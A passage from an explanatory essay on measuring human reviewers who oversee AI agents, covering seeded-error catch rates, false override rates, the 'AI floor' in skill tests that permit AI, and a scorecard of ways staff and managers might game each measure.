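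The airport system also did not separate false alarms from bags that officers rejected for ordinary reasons, such as a large bottle of water. Without a false alarm rate, nobody could calculate d′, so an officer who suspected every bag might have looked like one of the best.

European rules require extra training for officers who score below a threshold, and some airports attach rewards or penalties to the score. Yet in the last half-year, 82 percent of the officers had seen too few images for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. An insurer that disciplined an adjuster for missing 4 errors out of 20 would have much weaker evidence. It would be fairer to tell staff that seeding happens, show them each error they missed, let them dispute debatable seeds, and use early results only to decide who needs help. Reviewers should also be compared with others who handle similar cases, or the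 experienced ones who take the hardest claims will look like the worst.

One round of testing soon goes out of date, because people change as they get used to an agent. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials took account of this. They propose measuring the effect of first using an algorithm separately from the effect of getting used to it, and also measuring how people perform when it is taken away. In their design, some people would start and stop using the algorithm at different, randomly chosen times, while others would always have it or never have it. An insurer that introduces an agent office by office could do something similar by choosing the order at random.

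### Tests that allow AI

An employer that wants to know how well someone reviews before hiring her could give her a sample of the work. A realistic test should let her use AI, since she will use it in the job, but the AI may pass the test by itself.

Peh and colleagues call the chance of this the AI floor. It is the success rate of the best strategy that takes no skill, such as pasting the task into the assistant and sending back whatever it writes. If *F* is the chance that a candidate can do the human part of a task and *c* is the AI floor, her chance of passing is

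*c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

Suppose 40 percent of candidates have the skill and the AI alone passes half the time. Then out of every 100 candidates, 70 will pass, and 30 of those will have contributed nothing. When a candidate's ability matches the task's difficulty, the employer also learns only a third as much from a task the AI alone passes half the time as from one it cannot do, and so needs three such tasks to learn the same amount.

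An employer can estimate the floor before anyone takes the test by having the AI attempt the task repeatedly. Five failures in a row show only that the floor is probably below 45 percent, and it takes 29 failures in a row to show that the floor is probably below 10 percent.

Many familiar ways of making a task difficult did not work on the AI. It noticed conflicting figures in all ten attempts, and when it had both a draft with planted errors and the source document, it corrected every error. A reviewer in an office audit could likewise catch every planted error by giving the file to another assistant. That may be a good way to work, but the score would mostly measure the assistant's performance.

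Tasks held up better if new information arrived partway through, if the candidate had to act rather than write, or if the candidate then had to answer questions, with the AI switched off, about what their own work said or did. Peh and colleagues cite research in which about a third of programming students struggled to explain code they had submitted, including many whose code had passed every test.

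One test requires candidates both to catch errors and to leave correct statements alone. It records time but gives no marks for speed, because someone who sends the AI's answer unread will always finish first. Of 155 simulated attempts to pass by copying, one passed, 85 reached only the basic level, and 69 fell below it.

Ten of the 16 questions in an earlier set resisted plain copying, but only three of those ten held up in every condition when the researchers tried cleverer strategies, such as pasting the task in pieces or passing on each new message. All the results come from simulated candidates and one AI model, and nobody has yet compared scores with how people do in a real job. The researchers also work for the institute that is developing the test as a commercial product.

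### A scorecard for three jobs

No single measure works for every reviewer, but each job has a few that an employer could realistically collect.

| Reviewer | Measure | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims reviewer** | Catch rate on seeded claims | Learn what the seeds look like and warn colleagues |
| | False override rate on claims known to be right | Put doubtful claims on hold, so that they count as neither approved nor overridden |
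| | Appeals and reopened claims within a year | Pay anyone who complains, or discourage appeals |
| **Developer** | Defects found in review, as a share of all those found within 90 days | Report trivial flaws as defects, or record later bug fixes as new features |
| | Sound changes wrongly blocked | Approve everything |
| | Questions about an approved change, answered without AI | Memorise the agent's summary |
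| **Analyst** | Catch rate on seeded errors in figures and sources | Have another AI compare every figure and never consider the question |
| | Blind second review of a sample of reports | Agree on the answers with the second reviewer |
| | Relative AI reliance and self-reliance | Give careless first answers, then switch to the agent's |

Reporting a catch rate together with a false override rate prevents the simplest tricks, because approving everything brings the catch rate to zero and rejecting everything drives up the false override rate. A reviewer can still avoid both bad scores by putting claims on hold. Peh and colleagues sensibly count it as a false alarm when a candidate holds up work that breaks no written rule.

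Random selection also makes the other tricks harder. A developer who doesn't know which approvals she will be asked about would have to understand all of them. An analyst can't agree on answers in advance if she doesn't know which colleague will recheck which reports. If she gives careless first answers, her employer can see that they are less accurate than her work on tasks without the agent.

The analyst's scorecard should also give credit for stopping bad work. In the social science study, a researcher's refusal to approve a flawed result counted as successful oversight. An employer that counts only finished reports would record that refusal as lost output.

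Managers can also game the scorecard, because a team's catch rate will rise every year if nobody replaces the old seeded errors. The manager who reports the improvement often decides when to replace them, so someone outside the team should choose the seeded errors.
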